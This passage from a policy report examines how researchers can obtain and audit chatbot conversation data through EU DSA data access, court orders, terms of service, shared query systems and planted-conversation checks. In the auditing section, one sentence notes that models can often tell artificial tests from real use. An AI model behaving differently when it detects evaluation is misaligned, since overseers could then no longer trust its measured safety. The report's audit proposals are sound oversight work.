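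The law firm Matheson notes in its briefing *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that most companies with these duties are established in Ireland. Irish law leaves them little room to refuse, because under the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), a company "shall provide access to data" once the regulator has issued a request.

For sensitive data, the regulator can have researchers work in a secure computing environment, where they can analyse records but can't take them away. The company or a third party may run the environment, and the company shouldn't restrict which analytical tools the researchers use. In principle, this is much stronger than Anthropic's pilot, because a regulator picks the researchers and they might be able to check a classifier's labels against the conversations.

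It is unclear whether any of this applies to ordinary chats. According to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers users' prompts, including by searching the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) take this to mean that the law covers the search function, but that the status of the chat function remains open. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its private messages. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never use it.

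If Colin's chatbot is ChatGPT, an exchange in which it searched the web for one of his eleven number plates would probably be covered. Conversations in which they only discussed the silver car might not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that these could be covered too, because OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function could qualify as one. A regulator or a court would have to accept that argument before researchers could rely on it.

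The procedure has also been slow. It opened on 29 October 2025, and by 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, some about AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In mid-September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any, according to Bruns's notes on her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

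Vermeulen and Lemoine had written two weeks earlier that AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, was already using its access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results. AlgorithmWatch says it made a request in the first week of the new rules. Both accounts could be true if it was using the procedure but had not yet received any data.

The vetting is demanding. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. On 19 February 2026, the team learned that its application had been rejected for failing on five of seven counts, although two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

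Applicants also have to name the data they want without having seen what the company holds. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this the "data standoff". Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data to ease the problem, but Weller found the existing ones superficial. The problem would be worse with a chatbot. A researcher interested in cases like Colin's would need to know whether OpenAI has a classifier for delusions, what the classifier is called and how long OpenAI stores the results.

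Someone who applies for ChatGPT data in early January 2027 should therefore not expect a decision before late April, and the first applicants may well have to apply twice. Article 40 can't yet help with a safety question that needs an answer this winter. It could still matter a great deal later, because a company can't withdraw the access it provides when the findings become awkward.

### Court orders and terms of service

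A court can force a company to hand over text without any vetting of researchers. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, 20 times as many as in the first version of WildChat. But the conversations were for the parties' lawyers and experts, who wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced news articles, so a safety researcher couldn't use them to count conversations involving delusions.

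The Raine family's lawsuit put parts of one teenager's conversations into public filings, and the Center for Humane Technology argues that understanding such harms shouldn't depend on a death and a lawsuit. Outsiders also have no say in which records are disclosed, because the judge and the parties decide which ones matter to the dispute. A settlement can end disclosure at any time.

A company's terms of service can restrict researchers who collect data without its help. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic barred users from building systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI barred users from classifying individuals by their social behaviour or inferring sensitive attributes.

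These terms govern what people do with the models, so they affect using a model to label donated chats, but not reading the chats. A researcher with 200,000 donated conversations will want a strong model to label them, and labelling them for loneliness means inferring emotions. A study of chatbot harm might come under Anthropic's exception for safety, but the researcher would have to guess whether it does. The researcher could instead run an open model on the university's own computers, though the labels might be less accurate.

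Testers face a clearer obstacle. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms prohibit deliberately bypassing a chatbot's safeguards, even to expose a weakness. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. This would require very little of developers compared with the other steps in the table, since they would only have to refrain from enforcing some of their rules against researchers.

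### Sending the question to the data

In Sentinel, the system the FDA used to compare bleeding from two blood thinners, hospitals and insurers keep their own records and send back only totals. This works because they arrange the records in a common format, so the FDA can send each of them the same program and combine the results.

Anthropic's pilot worked similarly for one company. The Center for Humane Technology would like AI companies to build a shared version, so that researchers could ask them all the same question. Unlike counts of complaints, the answers wouldn't depend on how readily each product's users complain. A shared system might also ease companies' reluctance to reveal problems while their competitors reveal nothing.

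The common format would take work, because the companies would have to agree on what counts as a conversation, a user and an active week before their figures could be usefully compared. Suppose 1 in 1,000 replies confirms a delusion on each of two chatbots. Conversations average 20 replies on the first and 5 on the second, perhaps because the second starts a new conversation after every break. If the bad replies are spread at random, about 2% of conversations on the first chatbot contain one, compared with 0.5% on the second. The first looks four times as dangerous, although both confirm delusions at the same rate per reply.

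In a shared query system, an AI developer would answer questions about its own product, so it would have a stake in the answers. In Sentinel, the FDA's drug safety system, hospitals and insurers answer the queries. They have little to lose if a blood thinner turns out to cause bleeding, and the drug's manufacturer doesn't hold the records.

A third party could hold the records instead. The UK Biobank follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers from any country study the data. A chatbot equivalent could hold donated chat histories, which researchers could query without asking a developer. The resulting rates would describe only the volunteers, but they could help reveal when a developer's figure was badly wrong.

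### What an outsider would still have to check

A developer can follow every term of an agreement and still report a wrong figure, by mistake or on purpose. The Center for Humane Technology notes that researchers have to trust that the data are accurate and complete. Very small omissions matter when harms are rare. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of 250,000 conversations contains 190 cases. If 95 of them are missing, the measured rate halves, but the sample shrinks by only 0.04%, too little for anyone to notice. This could happen innocently if the developer had already deleted the conversations of banned accounts, or if users had deleted the chats that upset them.

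The same arithmetic applies to the clusters that Anthropic changed or withheld. If 4.28% of conversations were missing from a sample, a finding that half of all conversations had some feature could be off by about two percentage points in either direction. That error wouldn't matter for the questions the three groups asked. But 4.28% is more than 50 times 0.076%, so the missing part could contain every case of a rare harm. Nothing suggests that Anthropic removed such cases, and many of the changes may have affected only the wording of a description, but outsiders still have to take the company's reasons on trust.

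An auditor could test the sample with planted conversations. If testers with ordinary accounts held 10,000 conversations about being followed, and the developer then sampled 1 in 2,000 of all conversations, about five of the planted ones should be in the sample. The developer could confirm which ones without exposing anyone else. If the sampling is fair, the chance of finding none is about 0.7%. The developer would have to agree to the test without knowing which accounts were involved. The test would detect a filter that removed nearly all such conversations, but a filter that removed half would leave two or three, which could easily happen by chance.

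A developer can also commit to its sample before it learns the research question. It draws the conversations, computes a *hash* (a short code derived from the full list of conversation identifiers) and publishes the code. If anyone drops an awkward conversation after the results come in, the list will no longer produce the same code. This check can't detect a sample that was incomplete from the start.

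The classifier may also differ from its description because somebody changed the instructions or ran an older version. To check, an auditor can mix 200 known cases into the conversations it processes. If the developer claims 90% sensitivity, about 180 should be flagged, and a result of 150 would be far too low to blame on chance. The cases should be real, taken from donated chats, because models can often distinguish artificial tests from real use. To check specificity, the auditor would need many more harmless conversations. The auditor would also need the classifier's version history. The European Commission says that under the DSA, companies should give researchers documentation that includes a log of changes.

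Even with these tests, someone independent of the developer needs to read a few hundred flagged conversations and a larger number of unflagged ones, on the developer's premises if necessary. No outside researcher in Anthropic's pilot could do this. The pilot's privacy audit tested whether the published clusters exposed anyone, so it isn't evidence that the clusters were accurate. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI will face independent audits under the DSA. If those audits extend to the chat function, the auditors would be well placed to read the conversations.
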